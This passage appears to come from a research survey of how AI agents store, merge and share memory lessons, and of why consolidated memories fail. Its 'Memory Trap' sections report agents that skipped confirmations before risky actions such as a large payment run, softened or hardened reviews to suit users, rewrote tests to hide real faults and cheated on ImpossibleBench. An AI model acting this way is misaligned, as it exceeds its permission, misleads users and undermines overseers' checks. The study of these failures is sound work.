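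On one task, the agent didn't know the limit and assumed it was 20, but the software's default was 5. The agent requested the first page and received a full page of five items. Since this was fewer than 20, it concluded that it had reached the end and stopped. With a list of 23 items, it would have missed 18. The agent had completed this task without the rule.

The rule fails in this way whenever the agent assumes a limit larger than the real one, because every full page then looks short. If the agent assumes a limit that is too small, it only makes an extra request. The problem would not have appeared in runs where the agent had set the limit itself. The same model wrote all the lessons, so they could also share an unstated assumption, and counting them would not reveal it.

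IBM's developers reworded the rule by hand. Under the new version, the agent sets a page limit explicitly and continues until a page comes back empty, which works whatever the default is. The agent then completed the task again. Its completion rate on the hardest tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%, but that is only four more tasks out of 63, which could be chance.

Support therefore measures how often a lesson came up, so a common mistake can have high support. The counts in ExpeL are different because they record a language model's votes on whether an insight is good. The IBM pipeline has no signal to mark a rule as contradicted, out of date or harmful. Jayaram and colleagues call such a signal the most important missing component and would not run the system unattended without one.

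### Brevity bias and context collapse

IBM's 12-rule summary is an example of what *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls brevity bias, the tendency of systems that improve their own instructions to end up with short, generic ones. The paper cites a system for writing software tests that kept producing near-identical instructions to make sure that methods behave as expected. The advice is correct, but any programmer would already know it.

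They also describe context collapse, a sudden loss of information that can happen when a model rewrites the entire memory after each task. In their AppWorld example, the memory contained 18,282 tokens at step 60, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite reduced the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without any memory.

The ACE system keeps the memory as a list of separate entries, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or misled an agent. A language model proposes additions, and ordinary code inserts them, so no single step rewrites the whole list. On AppWorld, ACE raised the average score of DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4% to 59.4%.

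The IBM team ran ACE on DeepSeek-V3.2 to compare it with its own system. The IBM agent completed 89.3% of tasks and the ACE agent 80.4%, but the two used different prompts and had started from 79.8% and 72.0%. Their gains were similar, at 9.5 and 8.4 points. The clearer difference was in token use, which averaged 263,000 per task for the IBM agent and 634,000 for the ACE agent.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues note that not every task needs a long list of entries. A puzzle with a fixed strategy, for example, may need only one rule. ACE also depends on reliable feedback. When it learned from test questions without seeing the correct answers, it lowered accuracy at labelling terms in financial documents from 70.7% to 67.3%.

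### When a model keeps updating its memory

IBM merged a fixed set of lessons once and then tested the result. But an agent in daily use keeps producing runs, so its memory needs repeated updates. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the same runs either all at once or in small batches, with the model revising its memory after each batch.

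The paper's main test used a version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one into the other, such as recolouring the largest object. The researchers selected 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, then had it write lessons from the correct solutions and try the same puzzles again. Accuracy stayed at or near 100% when the model built the memory in one pass, but fell to 52.6% (10 of the 19) after ten rounds when it updated the memory after every puzzle. The main text also gives this accuracy as 54%, but the abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, which doesn't match the detailed results.

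Over ten repetitions, one-pass memory averaged 70.0% and repeated updating 55.8%, so the gap shrank from about 47 points to 14. The original 19 puzzles were ones the model had happened to solve, and some of those successes were probably lucky. A wider test used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory in at least half of ten runs. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. The drop from round one to round ten is the most convincing of these results, because choosing puzzles by their scores without memory can't explain it.

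The pattern also appeared on more realistic tasks. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent used Agent Workflow Memory, which turns runs into reusable procedures. It completed 64% of 50 purchases with procedures from 8 runs, but 20% with procedures from 128 runs, the same as without memory. One procedure had led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying something, and removing it raised the success rate. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, updating the memory in batches led to scores 17 to 38 points lower than building it in one pass.

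One might expect a more capable model to manage its memory better. Zhang, Lin and colleagues used the coding agent OpenCode to let four recent models freely inspect, revise and delete memory entries. The table gives the percentage of 50 ARC-AGI puzzles each model solved.

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
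| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

According to the paper's caption, every model fell to or below its score without memory, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above that score. Measuring the drop from the peak also exaggerates the damage, because the highest score in repeated tests on 50 puzzles is partly luck. GPT-5.5's peak was only one puzzle above its starting score. Comparing the first and last columns is fairer. Together the models solved 84 of 200 puzzles without memory and 78 after 400 steps, so by the end the memory was not helping overall, although it had clearly helped three of the models earlier.

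The researchers ruled out prompt length as the main cause, because adding up to 790,000 tokens of other puzzles changed accuracy by less than four points. They also tried to compensate for a damaged memory by automatically improving the solver's instructions. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%, but the improved instructions were to treat the memory as a tentative hint and ignore it if it conflicted with the examples.

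### Why the memories went wrong

Zhang, Lin and colleagues identify three causes. The first is wrong grouping. Their puzzles came from six families, each with its own way of picking out objects. A model that had to merge after every batch often combined solutions from different families into one lesson. The same model could tell the families apart when it was free to wait, but its memory covered all six only after 71 steps, or 568 examples. Batches that mixed several kinds of task also did more damage than batches of one kind.

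Merging also removed the conditions under which a lesson applied. Some ALFWorld tasks ask the agent to move an object, and others ask it to clean the object first. A lesson about carrying an object straight to its destination works for the first kind of task but not the second, and the agent may follow it on both once the lesson no longer mentions which task it came from. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, an agent using a memory built up over 15 tasks scored 203 points lower than one using a new memory for each task. A language model that reviewed the entries judged about five times as many to be too general in the accumulated memory.

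The remaining cause is overfitting, in which a memory fits the examples it came from too closely. When the researchers repeatedly fed the model puzzles from one family, it still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

Another experiment tested which part of an update causes the harm. GPT-5.4 received one puzzle at a time for 400 steps, under different restrictions on how it could change the memory.

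| What the update could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Only add entries, with the earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original solutions, with no merging | 76.6% |

Without memory, accuracy was 38.6%. Accuracy was far higher when the model could delete entries but not edit them, so much of the loss came from editing. Hiding the earlier entries also helped, presumably because the model couldn't build on its own mistakes. Even then, accuracy stayed below that of the original solutions, so the first summary had already lost something. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the three middle figures have no error bars, and hiding earlier entries stopped helping when the updates came in batches of eight.

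*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports a similar loss of detail in stored facts. It measures how often repeated rounds of extraction and merging changed an event's status, meaning whether it was planned, uncertain or had happened. With the model Gemma, these errors rose from 15.8% of memories at extraction to 78.1% by round four, and with Qwen they rose from 12.0% to 92.6%. Other conditions also changed between rounds, so these figures show a trend but don't isolate its cause.

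### How both studies can be right

IBM found that consolidated lessons help, while Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that consolidation ruins them, but they tested different procedures. IBM's lessons came from a fixed set of runs, and the agent never wrote new lessons from runs in which it had followed the merged rules. The model could merge only equivalent lessons, and 144 of DeepSeek's 191 rules were single lessons that had not been merged with any others. IBM's procedure is much closer to the one-pass memory that did well in the ARC-AGI tests than to the memory that the model rewrote after every puzzle.

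Both teams also found that compression loses useful detail. IBM's 12-rule summary gave less than a third of the full set's gain. The IBM study doesn't show what would happen after hundreds of further updates, but the pagination rule suggests at least some errors would survive them. IBM also didn't compare its rules with keeping the raw runs, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues found to be a strong alternative.

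Timing also matters. In the ARC-AGI tests, accuracy after 400 steps was 59.0% when the model updated after every 32 puzzles and 43.2% when it updated after each one. *Auto-Dreamer* reports that its system did better on ScienceWorld when it consolidated after every 10 tasks than after every task or every 20. A single task gave the system too little to compare, and 20 probably gave it too much to read within its limits.

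Auto-Dreamer is also evidence that repeated consolidation can work. It selects entries that are new or recently used, rereads the runs they came from and replaces them with a smaller set. Agents completed 41.1% of ScienceWorld tasks with memory that grew throughout the test, compared with 28.7% without memory. The researchers trained the merging model by rewarding it when agents performed better with its entries. Without this training, the same procedure reached 31.4%, so access to the original runs was not enough on its own.

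Auto-Dreamer's successes and failures show how hard it is to choose the right level of detail. For a task about animal lifespans, the store contained entries naming both the crocodile and the sea turtle as the longest-lived. Auto-Dreamer replaced them with advice to compare the available animals, and the agent succeeded. In a household task, the agent had to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp. The trained system had replaced the locations of such objects with general advice on examining things, and the agent kept searching the wrong desk. The untrained system kept more of these details and did better on that type of task.

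### Anthropic's dreaming

Anthropic sells a form of consolidation called "dreaming" as part of Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents. The company announced it on 6 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents 'dream'* (2026). Anthropic's documentation, *Dreams*, still listed it as a research preview.

A dream is a background job that reads one existing memory store and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store. In the new store, it merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds any new patterns it found. The job usually takes between a few minutes and a few hours. A developer can give it general instructions, such as to focus on coding style and ignore one-off debugging notes. Requests to change a particular sentence usually have no effect, so the developer has to make those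 corrections directly in the new store.

The sessions can come from several agents. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) presents this as a main advantage, because a single agent can't see which mistakes other agents keep making. It reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. It doesn't give the number of tasks, the starting rate or a comparison with ordinary memory, so the figure is hard to interpret.

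The dream never changes the original store, so a developer can compare it with the new version and discard the new one. This guards against the sudden losses that Zhang, Hu and colleagues observed. Anthropic also lets customers apply the changes automatically, in which case a bad merge can reach the agents before anyone has read it.

Preferring the latest value works well for facts that change, such as a product's price, but it is riskier for lessons about causes. In the online shop, an agent might correctly note that checkout tests fail while the database is starting. If an agent later writes that the tests simply tend to fail the first time, a dream that treats the two notes as contradictory could keep the newer, worse explanation. Support, meaning the number of lessons behind an entry, would offer another way to compare them, but Jayaram and colleagues found no sign in Anthropic's documentation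 that dreaming records it.

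## Recording where a lesson applies

Agent A's advice to rerun the checkout tests was sound on A's machine but misled agent B, because A didn't record where it applied. Repeatedly merging notes tends to remove that information, but an agent can also lose it when writing a single note about one conversation.

### Errors in writing and errors in reading

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) defines overgeneralisation by comparing three sets of situations. *H* is the interaction history an agent learned from, *m* is the memory that stores the lesson, and π is the agent that later reads that memory.

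- sc(*H*) contains the situations in which the history justifies the lesson.
- sc(*m*) contains the situations that the memory's wording covers.
- sc_π(*m*) contains the situations in which the agent acts on the memory.

A writing error occurs when the wording covers situations that the history does not support. In symbols, some part of sc(*m*) lies outside sc(*H*):

sc(*m*) \ sc(*H*) ≠ ∅

Suppose the agent acts on the memory in a situation *x* outside sc(*H*). If *x* is inside sc(*m*), the agent followed a note that was too broad. If *x* is also outside sc(*m*), the agent went beyond the note, which is a reading error.

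In the online shop, the history justified rerunning the tests only after a "connection refused" message on A's machine. The note covered any failure of the checkout tests, so B followed it correctly, and the error was in the writing. If the note had named that message and B had rerun the tests after a different one, the error would have been in the reading. Better notes can prevent writing errors, but readers may still ignore the conditions.

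The condition in a note can also be too broad. Zhang, Lin and colleagues give an example from ScienceWorld, where a memory suggested using a lighter, a fire source or an oven for "state-change tasks", even though those tasks include freezing.

Liang and colleagues illustrate the cost of a lost condition with two versions of a note. Acting without checking is right in the original context *c*₀ and harmful everywhere else:

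*m*_full = (act, *c*₀)  and  *m*_gist = (act, ·)

The dot means that the second note has no condition. Suppose the original context makes up 10% of 1,000 later tasks. An agent that follows the full note exactly acts without checking only on the 100 tasks where the advice applies. With the shortened note, it acts without checking on all 1,000, and 900 of those actions are harmful. The harm rate rises from zero to *P*(*x* ≠ *c*₀), or 90%, even though the advice is still right for the original context. Even with the full note, an agent that ignored the condition on a third of the other 900 tasks would act wrongly on 300.

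The example assumes that the agent sees the note every time, whereas a store that retrieves entries by similarity would show it less often.

### From a deleted file to a payment run

The paper's first experiment began with 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting a TODO file or revoking an unused development token. When the agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user objected with one of six phrases, like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

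The researchers then started a new session with a much more serious simulated task. The agent received either its note, the raw transcript of the chore, or no memory. A language model rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the later tasks at 9. The instructions for the later tasks still told the agent to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted.

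After deleting some benchmark results, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a note that the user did not want to be asked for confirmation before it acted. It later had to apply the settings for a payment run that would have sent about $1.2 million to an unverified external account. It applied them unchecked every time when it had the note, compared with none of ten attempts without it.

The table covers 200 tasks, half in coding and half in everyday life. In each task, inspecting the situation would reveal a reason to ask the user before acting. The figures are the percentages of attempts in which the agent acted without asking, averaged over the two halves.

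| Model | No memory | Raw transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5 | 33.4 | 80.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5 | 17.0 | 53.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.2 | 11.4 | 38.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 4.9 |

All the notes came from coding tasks, but for every model the rates on everyday tasks were within nine percentage points of the rates on coding tasks.

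Another 100 tasks had no user to ask, but the agent could run a slower, optional check that would reveal the problem. In one, it had to cancel a duplicate appointment, and comparing the records would have shown that the two bookings belonged to different people. The user in the original chore had only waived confirmation, but the notes led the agent to skip these checks too. On the coding half, Sonnet 4.6 acted without checking in 66% of attempts, up from less than 1%.

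A request for speed had a similar effect. When the user said "you should prioritize speed here", only 32 of 575 notes recorded that the request applied to that task. The notes raised Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions to between 51% and 72%, depending on the set of tasks.

The results show that an ordinary request can have dangerous effects in a later session, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice. Liang and colleagues deliberately chose later tasks outside the scope of the original request, and the program loaded the note every time.

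### Why narrower notes are not enough

To examine the writing errors, the researchers had a language model rate the scope of each instruction and note on a five-level scale. The lowest level was permission for one action on one occasion, and the highest was general permission that included irreversible actions affecting other people. Of 599 notes, 93.0% were broader than the instruction, by an average of about two levels.

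But the ratings did not reliably predict what agents would do. Notes rated at the three lowest levels led to unsafe actions in 79.1% of attempts, compared with 86.0% for notes rated at the highest. GPT-5.6 wrote much narrower notes than the Claude models. Only 15% of its permission notes stated a standing rule, compared with 69% to 94% of theirs. Its notes still increased unsafe actions on every set of tasks.

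The wording of notes does have some effect. When Sonnet 4.6's memory file already contained a long profile of the user's unrelated interests, fewer of its new notes stated a standing rule, and its average rate of unsafe actions fell from 80% to 53%. Reading the notes can therefore catch some problems, but a developer also needs to observe how agents behave when they use the notes, including on tasks just outside the intended scope.

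Raw transcripts make the two kinds of error easier to tell apart, because a transcript contains the original conversation and can't broaden a lesson's scope through its wording. An agent reading it can see that the user was talking about a scratch file. Any unsafe action that a transcript causes is therefore a reading error, in which the agent infers a general rule from one occasion. These errors raised Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions from 0.5% to 33.4%.

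The advantage of transcripts also depended on the task. On tasks involving a single item, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took 4 to 20 times as many unsafe actions with notes as with transcripts. But when the agent had to apply a batch of decisions that someone had supposedly reviewed, Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions was about 83% with either. Liang and colleagues could not explain the difference because the batch tasks differed from the others in several ways.

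An agent system can instead store the conditions separately from the advice. *CAVE-Mem* (2026) describes giving each stored experience explicit conditions for its use and vetoes for situations where it doesn't apply. It also allows for using no experience at all. A program can check these conditions, but someone still has to identify the right ones.

### Memories that change an agent's judgment

Another experiment tested whether a user's emotional state could affect later reviews of their work. Some users described a painful event and asked for kindness. Others described harm from feedback that had let errors through, and wanted strict criticism. The agents wrote notes about these conversations and then reviewed mathematics, arguments and poems in new sessions.

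With memory of earlier requests for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 missed errors in 29.3% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22.0% without memory. When agents learned that the user had written the weaker of two poems, the share of pairs in which they preferred the user's poem rose by 26 to 35 percentage points on all five Claude models. In one case, a user who had failed an exam later submitted a probability calculation with the answer 12/221 instead of 11/221. Opus 4.7 missed the mistake in two of ten reviews without memory, but it missed it with nine of the ten notes it had written.

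Requests for strict criticism had the opposite effect. Opus 4.7 reported flaws in 60.5% of sound arguments, compared with about 1% without memory. The sample had only 40 arguments, but the change was large, and the rate also rose sharply for the other four Claude models.

The scope of these requests is less clear than that of permission to delete a file. One user had asked for harsh criticism specifically of arguments, so that user arguably wanted a strict review of an argument. The mistake was to change the conclusion as well as the tone, since neither kind of user had asked for a false verdict.

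### A repair method outside its scope

The memory in the third experiment is the most like the lessons in a shared store, because it was a correct technical procedure. Each task had a small program and a failing test. The developers had deliberately changed the program's behavior, but nobody had updated the test, so the right repair was to change the test. After ten such repairs, agents often wrote notes telling themselves to treat the code as correct and update the test.

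The agents then faced 50 cases in which the test was correct and the code was faulty, but they could not edit the code. The right response was to leave the test failing and report the fault. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.7 instead hid the fault in 77% to 82% of attempts with notes, and in at most 12% without memory. In one case, the code gave unknown users administrator rights, and agents usually hid this by rewriting the test to expect it.

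Raw transcripts of the same repairs had little effect on most models. Sonnet 5 hid 0.8% of the faults with transcripts but 82.3% with notes. Sonnet 4.6 was the exception, hiding 44.7% with transcripts. Fable 5 hid none with transcripts, but its safety classifier ended 90.7% of those sessions, so that result is weak evidence of how it would have used the transcripts.

More capable models were not always safer. In the ImpossibleBench programming benchmark, the tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. With repair notes on this benchmark, Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%, although permission notes had affected it less than most models. Sonnet 4.6's rate rose by only four percentage points, and Fable 5's rose from 18% to 19%.

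### When the reader works for someone else

Liang and colleagues always returned a memory to the model that had formed it. A shared store would plausibly have the same problem, though this is an inference, because other agents have even less information about the original conversation. A note that "the user" doesn't want confirmation could reach an agent working for someone who never gave that permission. Ding and colleagues describe a design that would limit this risk, in which a user's stated intent applies to one session and can reduce an agent's access rights but never expand them.

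More direct evidence exists about other kinds of information. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, studied an agent that served several users from shared memory or a shared conversation. In one example, a user asked for the number of patients "last year" and explained that this meant the past 12 months. The agent stored that explanation and applied it when another user asked the same question about the calendar year, so it answered two instead of zero.

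Such conventions changed the results of 57% to 71% of later runs across two clinical databases and a simulated Slack workspace. This shows that a harmless explanation from one user can lead an agent to give another user a wrong answer. The figures don't estimate how often agents in use make such mistakes, because the researchers designed the conventions to cause errors on related tasks and used the older model GPT-4o.

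The team also tried removing local conventions before storing an interaction. This reduced the rate from 57% to 6% in Slack, but only from 71% to 33% on one clinical database and from 60% to 41% on the other. The clinical memories included program code, where a convention could remain after the system had removed it from the text. A user might then receive a confident wrong answer with no sign of where it came from.

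Another approach is to keep the information and record whose it is. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced one of a user's stored passwords with another person's. When the memory presented it as the user's own, seven models logged in with it in 80% to 94% of runs. In a separate comparison using notes about earlier sessions, naming the owner in each note reduced such misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1.

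The position of the name also seemed to matter. When the researchers added an owner tag to the end of each record instead, Claude Sonnet 5's misuse fell only from 31 to 28 of 35 runs. A wrong name restored much of the misuse, so the software should take the owner's identity from the login session rather than let a model guess it. An agent can compare an owner's name with the user's fairly easily, but conditions such as "only if the database is still starting" require more judgment, so the same method may work less well for lessons.

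### Sharing procedures and keeping preferences private

The same run can contain both a procedure that applies to many users and a choice that applies to only one. In *After the Fix*, Zhang and Lin (2026) tested whether an agent did better on a new task after correcting an earlier, related one. On a benchmark of insurance and consulting workflows, agents completed 42% of tasks without memory, 23% with the full record of a failed attempt, and 67% when that record included an accepted correction. On a benchmark of banking, law and consulting tasks, corrected memories gave no comparable benefit.

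Individual runs suggest why. The workflow tasks often required the agent to open a ticket, do the work and close the ticket, whatever the customer wanted. In a banking task, by contrast, the user asked for mid-year discounting, a way of valuing future payments. The memory described full-year discounting as approved because an earlier user had accepted an answer that used it. The agent calculated both versions and submitted the full-year one. The earlier user's approval did not show that the method suited other requests.

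*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a system that stores preferences separately from procedures. Each user's agent has a private store of each, while a shared pool contains only procedures. A shared procedure can specify which preferences the agent should look up, but it shouldn't contain the preferences themselves. For a drinks order, it might include a step to check how much ice the user likes. The agent then searches that user's preferences, and the software prevents it from searching anyone else's.

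ShareMem adds procedures to the pool in two stages:

1. After an eligible run, the system finds up to five related procedures in the user's own store. A language model can add, replace or remove entries, or leave the store unchanged. Its instructions are to replace personal details with placeholders.
2. For each accepted edit, the system finds up to five related entries in the shared pool. The model decides separately how to change the pool, so removing a local procedure doesn't automatically remove the shared one.

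If the first stage makes no changes, nothing reaches the second. On a coding benchmark with the model Qwen 3.6-27B, this setup used about half as many tokens as also sending every session directly to the shared pool, and its average score was higher (69.3 compared with 65.6). In three separate tests, the pools ended up with 40, 17 and 1 entries. The test with one entry had the highest score, which suggests that the agents did not need much detail from the pool on this benchmark.

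When a new task arrives, ShareMem uses a method called scope-first retrieval. For a task on a website, it first looks for local and shared procedures from the same site, ranks them together and selects up to five. If there are fewer than five, it fills the remaining places from the same subdomain, then the wider domain, then other sites. A procedure from another site can't displace one from the same site, even if its wording is more similar to the task.

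In a test with Qwen, scope-first retrieval raised the proportion of retrieved entries from the right website from 59% to 95%. Qwen's performance improved much less. Over three runs, it completed 47.2% of steps correctly with scope-first retrieval and 46.2% with an ordinary similarity search. Gemma 4-26B did no better with scope-first retrieval, scoring 43.1% compared with 43.3% for similarity search. ShareMem's scope labels are also fairly coarse. They record things such as the website or type of service, and the coding benchmark uses a single scope for everything.

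### Where sharing helped

Across four models, ShareMem raised the share of correct steps on Mind2Web, a benchmark of recorded website tasks, by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points compared with the user's own memory. The researchers also tested a version that shared everything, including preferences. It labelled other users' preferences with their source and instructed the agent to treat them only as weak hints.

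In the table, the service figures are the percentages of simulated tasks, such as ordering food or booking travel, completed on VitaBench 2.0. The coding figures are scores out of 100 on MemoryCode for following each user's coding rules.

| Model | Services: own memory | Services: ShareMem | Services: share everything | Coding: own memory | Coding: ShareMem | Coding: share everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
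| Qwen 3.6-27B | 26.9 | 29.1 | 25.9 | 66.4 | 69.3 | 67.4 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 22.6 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 77.2 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 18.3 | 19.7 | 18.2 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 50.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.9 | 23.1 | 23.0 | 68.1 | 69.0 | 63.0 |

ShareMem had the highest average score in every row, but some differences were tiny. With ShareMem, DeepSeek scored less than 0.2 points higher on coding than it did with its user's own memory. Access to the user's own preferences helped far more than sharing did. For Qwen, those preferences alone raised the service score from 7.0% to 26.9% and the coding score from 2.6 to 59.8.

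Sharing everything sometimes led agents to use the wrong person's preferences despite the labels. In one case, the user liked extra ice in milk tea, but Qwen ordered it hot because another user had done so. Repeated checks by a language model confirmed such misuse in about 3.4% of the failed tasks in which agents had seen other users' preferences. The checks could have missed cases, but misuse may not be the only reason for the lower scores. Other users' entries could also take up to three of the ten places for preferences, leaving less room for the current user's.

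Sharing helped less when a user's agent already had more relevant experience. In the main Mind2Web test, the user's own memory contained nothing from the website being tested, and Qwen gained 4.1 points from sharing. The gain fell to 1.3 points when about half the tasks had relevant local experience, and disappeared when almost all the tasks had it.

The source of the shared procedures mattered too. In a further test with human demonstrations, ShareMem scored 4.7 points higher than local memory. When Hu and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with agents' own runs, including failed actions, the advantage shrank to 0.3 points. Most stores learn from agents' runs, so the smaller gain may be closer to what an unfiltered store would achieve.

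Separating preferences from procedures also doesn't settle where a procedure applies. The advice to update a failing test contains no personal preference, so it could enter a shared pool unchanged. Permission is even harder to classify, because one user's wish to skip confirmation can look like an efficient way to do the task. ShareMem instructs the model to remove "unnecessary" confirmation from shared procedures when the task already authorises the action. The researchers did not test whether this makes agents act unsafely for other users, but the results with permission notes suggest that this should be tested.

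## Testing a lesson before it is shared

A developer can hold back a new lesson until a test shows that it helps. Researchers have tried four kinds of test: giving the lesson a trial period with one agent, running the same tasks with and without it, keeping a running estimate of how likely it is to help, and checking its claims against the environment.

### A trial period with one agent

The cheapest test uses work that agents are doing anyway. In *CoMem*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave each agent in a team a private store, which the other agents can't read, alongside a shared pool. New lessons start in the private store. If the agent goes too many tasks in a row without retrieving a lesson (about five or six, depending on the benchmark), the system deletes it. The rule for moving a lesson *m* to the shared pool is:

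promote *m* if *N*(*m*) ≥ *N*_min and *R̄*(*m*) ≥ *R̄*

*N*(*m*) is the number of tasks in which the agent has retrieved *m*, and *N*_min is 3. *R̄*(*m*) is the average score on those tasks, and *R̄* is a moving average of scores on all tasks.

Three uses give little evidence that a lesson helps. Suppose every task ends in success or failure and agents succeed on 70% of them. A lesson that makes no difference then has a 34% chance (0.7³) of three successes in a row, which is enough for promotion. If it isn't promoted then, it can still qualify after more uses.

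The paper describes promotion as "cross-agent verification", but only the agent that owns a lesson can retrieve it during its trial. Other agents first use it after promotion, even though Chang and colleagues found that memory from one model can make another perform worse.

Promotion isn't final. After each task in which agents retrieve a shared entry, the system updates the entry's score *S*:

*U* = *wR* + (1 − *w*)*L*

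*S*′ = (1 − *α*)*S* + 100*αU*

*R* is the task score and *L* is the average rating that a language model gives the entry on behalf of each agent, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The system removes an entry if *S* stays below a threshold. Yu and colleagues set the threshold to 30 and both *w* and *α* to 0.5. With these settings, an entry that sounds convincing can stay in the pool even if every task fails. In that case, if the model keeps rating the entry at 0.8, *U* is 0.4 and *S* settles at 40.

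The table shows the success rates of agent teams using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on ALFWorld and on PDDL, a benchmark of planning problems. Each row is a different way of organising the team. G-Memory is an earlier shared memory without private stores.

| Team | ALFWorld: no memory | ALFWorld: G-Memory | ALFWorld: CoMem | PDDL: no memory | PDDL: G-Memory | PDDL: CoMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
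| AutoGen | 79.10 | 72.39 | 88.81 | 69.52 | 72.05 | 74.44 |
| DyLAN | 80.60 | 71.64 | 87.31 | 67.78 | 59.53 | 69.50 |
| MacNet | 79.85 | 84.33 | 89.55 | 60.78 | 57.08 | 70.19 |
| CARD | 84.33 | 91.04 | 90.30 | 70.01 | 56.62 | 72.74 |

CoMem beat having no memory in all eight comparisons, while G-Memory did so in three. G-Memory scored higher than CoMem on ALFWorld with CARD, but probably by only one task, since the ALFWorld percentages are consistent with a test of 134 tasks.

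CoMem's gains depend on its settings. On PDDL with AutoGen, it scored 74.4% when the limit for unused private lessons was five tasks. It scored 66.2% with a limit of three and 67.3% with a limit of eight, both below the 69.5% without memory. The main results use the best limit. The researchers also tried writing lessons straight into the shared pool, with no private stores and no trial, and the score fell to 65.1%. Because this test removed both at once, it doesn't show how much the promotion rule contributed.

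Yu and colleagues also argue that unfiltered sharing makes agents alike. They say agents with different roles overwrite one another's lessons until they all follow the same average advice and choose actions in the same way. They didn't measure how alike the agents became. Their evidence is that other shared memories often lowered success rates, but bad entries could do that without making agents alike. A direct test would put agents with different roles in the same situation and compare their choices before and after sharing.

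### Why a good average can mislead

A trial of this kind compares tasks that may differ in difficulty. In the online shop, suppose that agents succeed on 70% of all tasks. They retrieve one lesson only when they edit product descriptions, which is easy work, and they succeed on 90% of those tasks. With a score of 0.90 against an average of 0.70, the lesson earns promotion. But the agents would have succeeded on 92% of the same tasks without it:

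0.90 − 0.70 = (0.90 − 0.92) + (0.92 − 0.70) = −0.02 + 0.22

The lesson's own effect is −0.02, and the other 0.22 comes from the tasks being easy. A good lesson can also fail the trial. One that raised success on difficult refund tasks from 0.40 to 0.55 would fail because 0.55 is below the average for all tasks.

*When to Forget* (Simsek, 2026) tested a similar score, Memory Worth, in simulations where each memory had a known true value. Memory Worth is the share of successes among the tasks in which an agent retrieved the memory. When the simulation retrieved memories at random, the ranking by score correlated at 0.89 with the true ranking (1 would be perfect). When task difficulty influenced retrieval, the correlation fell to about −0.33, so better memories tended to score lower. Counting only hard tasks raised the correlation to about 0.14, which is still weak.

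Lessons that agents always retrieve together cause another problem, because they share every success and failure and so receive the same average score. *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its own scores, which are also averages over the tasks in which an entry appeared.

If agents never retrieve a lesson, they produce no evidence about whether it helps. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, found that agents never retrieved 54% of the memories needed to answer questions on LongMemEval, and 67% on LoCoMo, another benchmark of long conversations. Deleting such a memory changes nothing, so it can look worthless. They propose reserving a few places in the prompt for randomly assigned memories, with each memory appearing almost equally often. With 90 questions, two reserved places and 32 memories, each memory appears five or six times.

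Random assignment made the method better at identifying needed memories, raising its score from 0.54 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the estimates did not predict which memories would help with new questions. This may be less of a problem for general lessons than for the personal facts in these benchmarks, which are often relevant to only one question.

A paired comparison runs each task with and without the lesson, so that differences in difficulty between tasks don't skew the result. *MemCredit* (2026) describes a strict version for web agents, in which both runs start from the same saved state and the prompts are identical except that one includes a particular memory.

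Paired results still vary by chance. If the two runs of each task vary independently, about 1,600 pairs are needed for the drop from 0.92 to 0.90 to be twice its standard error. About 100 pairs would show that the lesson doesn't have the 20-point advantage seen in the trial. Small harms therefore take many pairs to detect. In *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), useful memories changed the task score by an average of +0.307, irrelevant ones by −0.009 and harmful ones by −0.033.

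### Looking for tasks on which a lesson fails

A lesson can help on tasks like the one it came from and do damage elsewhere, so the choice of test tasks matters too. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) treat each lesson as a hypothesis and try to falsify it. A language model writes down when the lesson applies, what the agent should do differently and what effect to expect. It also names a verifier, a program that scores the result. The agent then attempts 40 tasks with and without the lesson:

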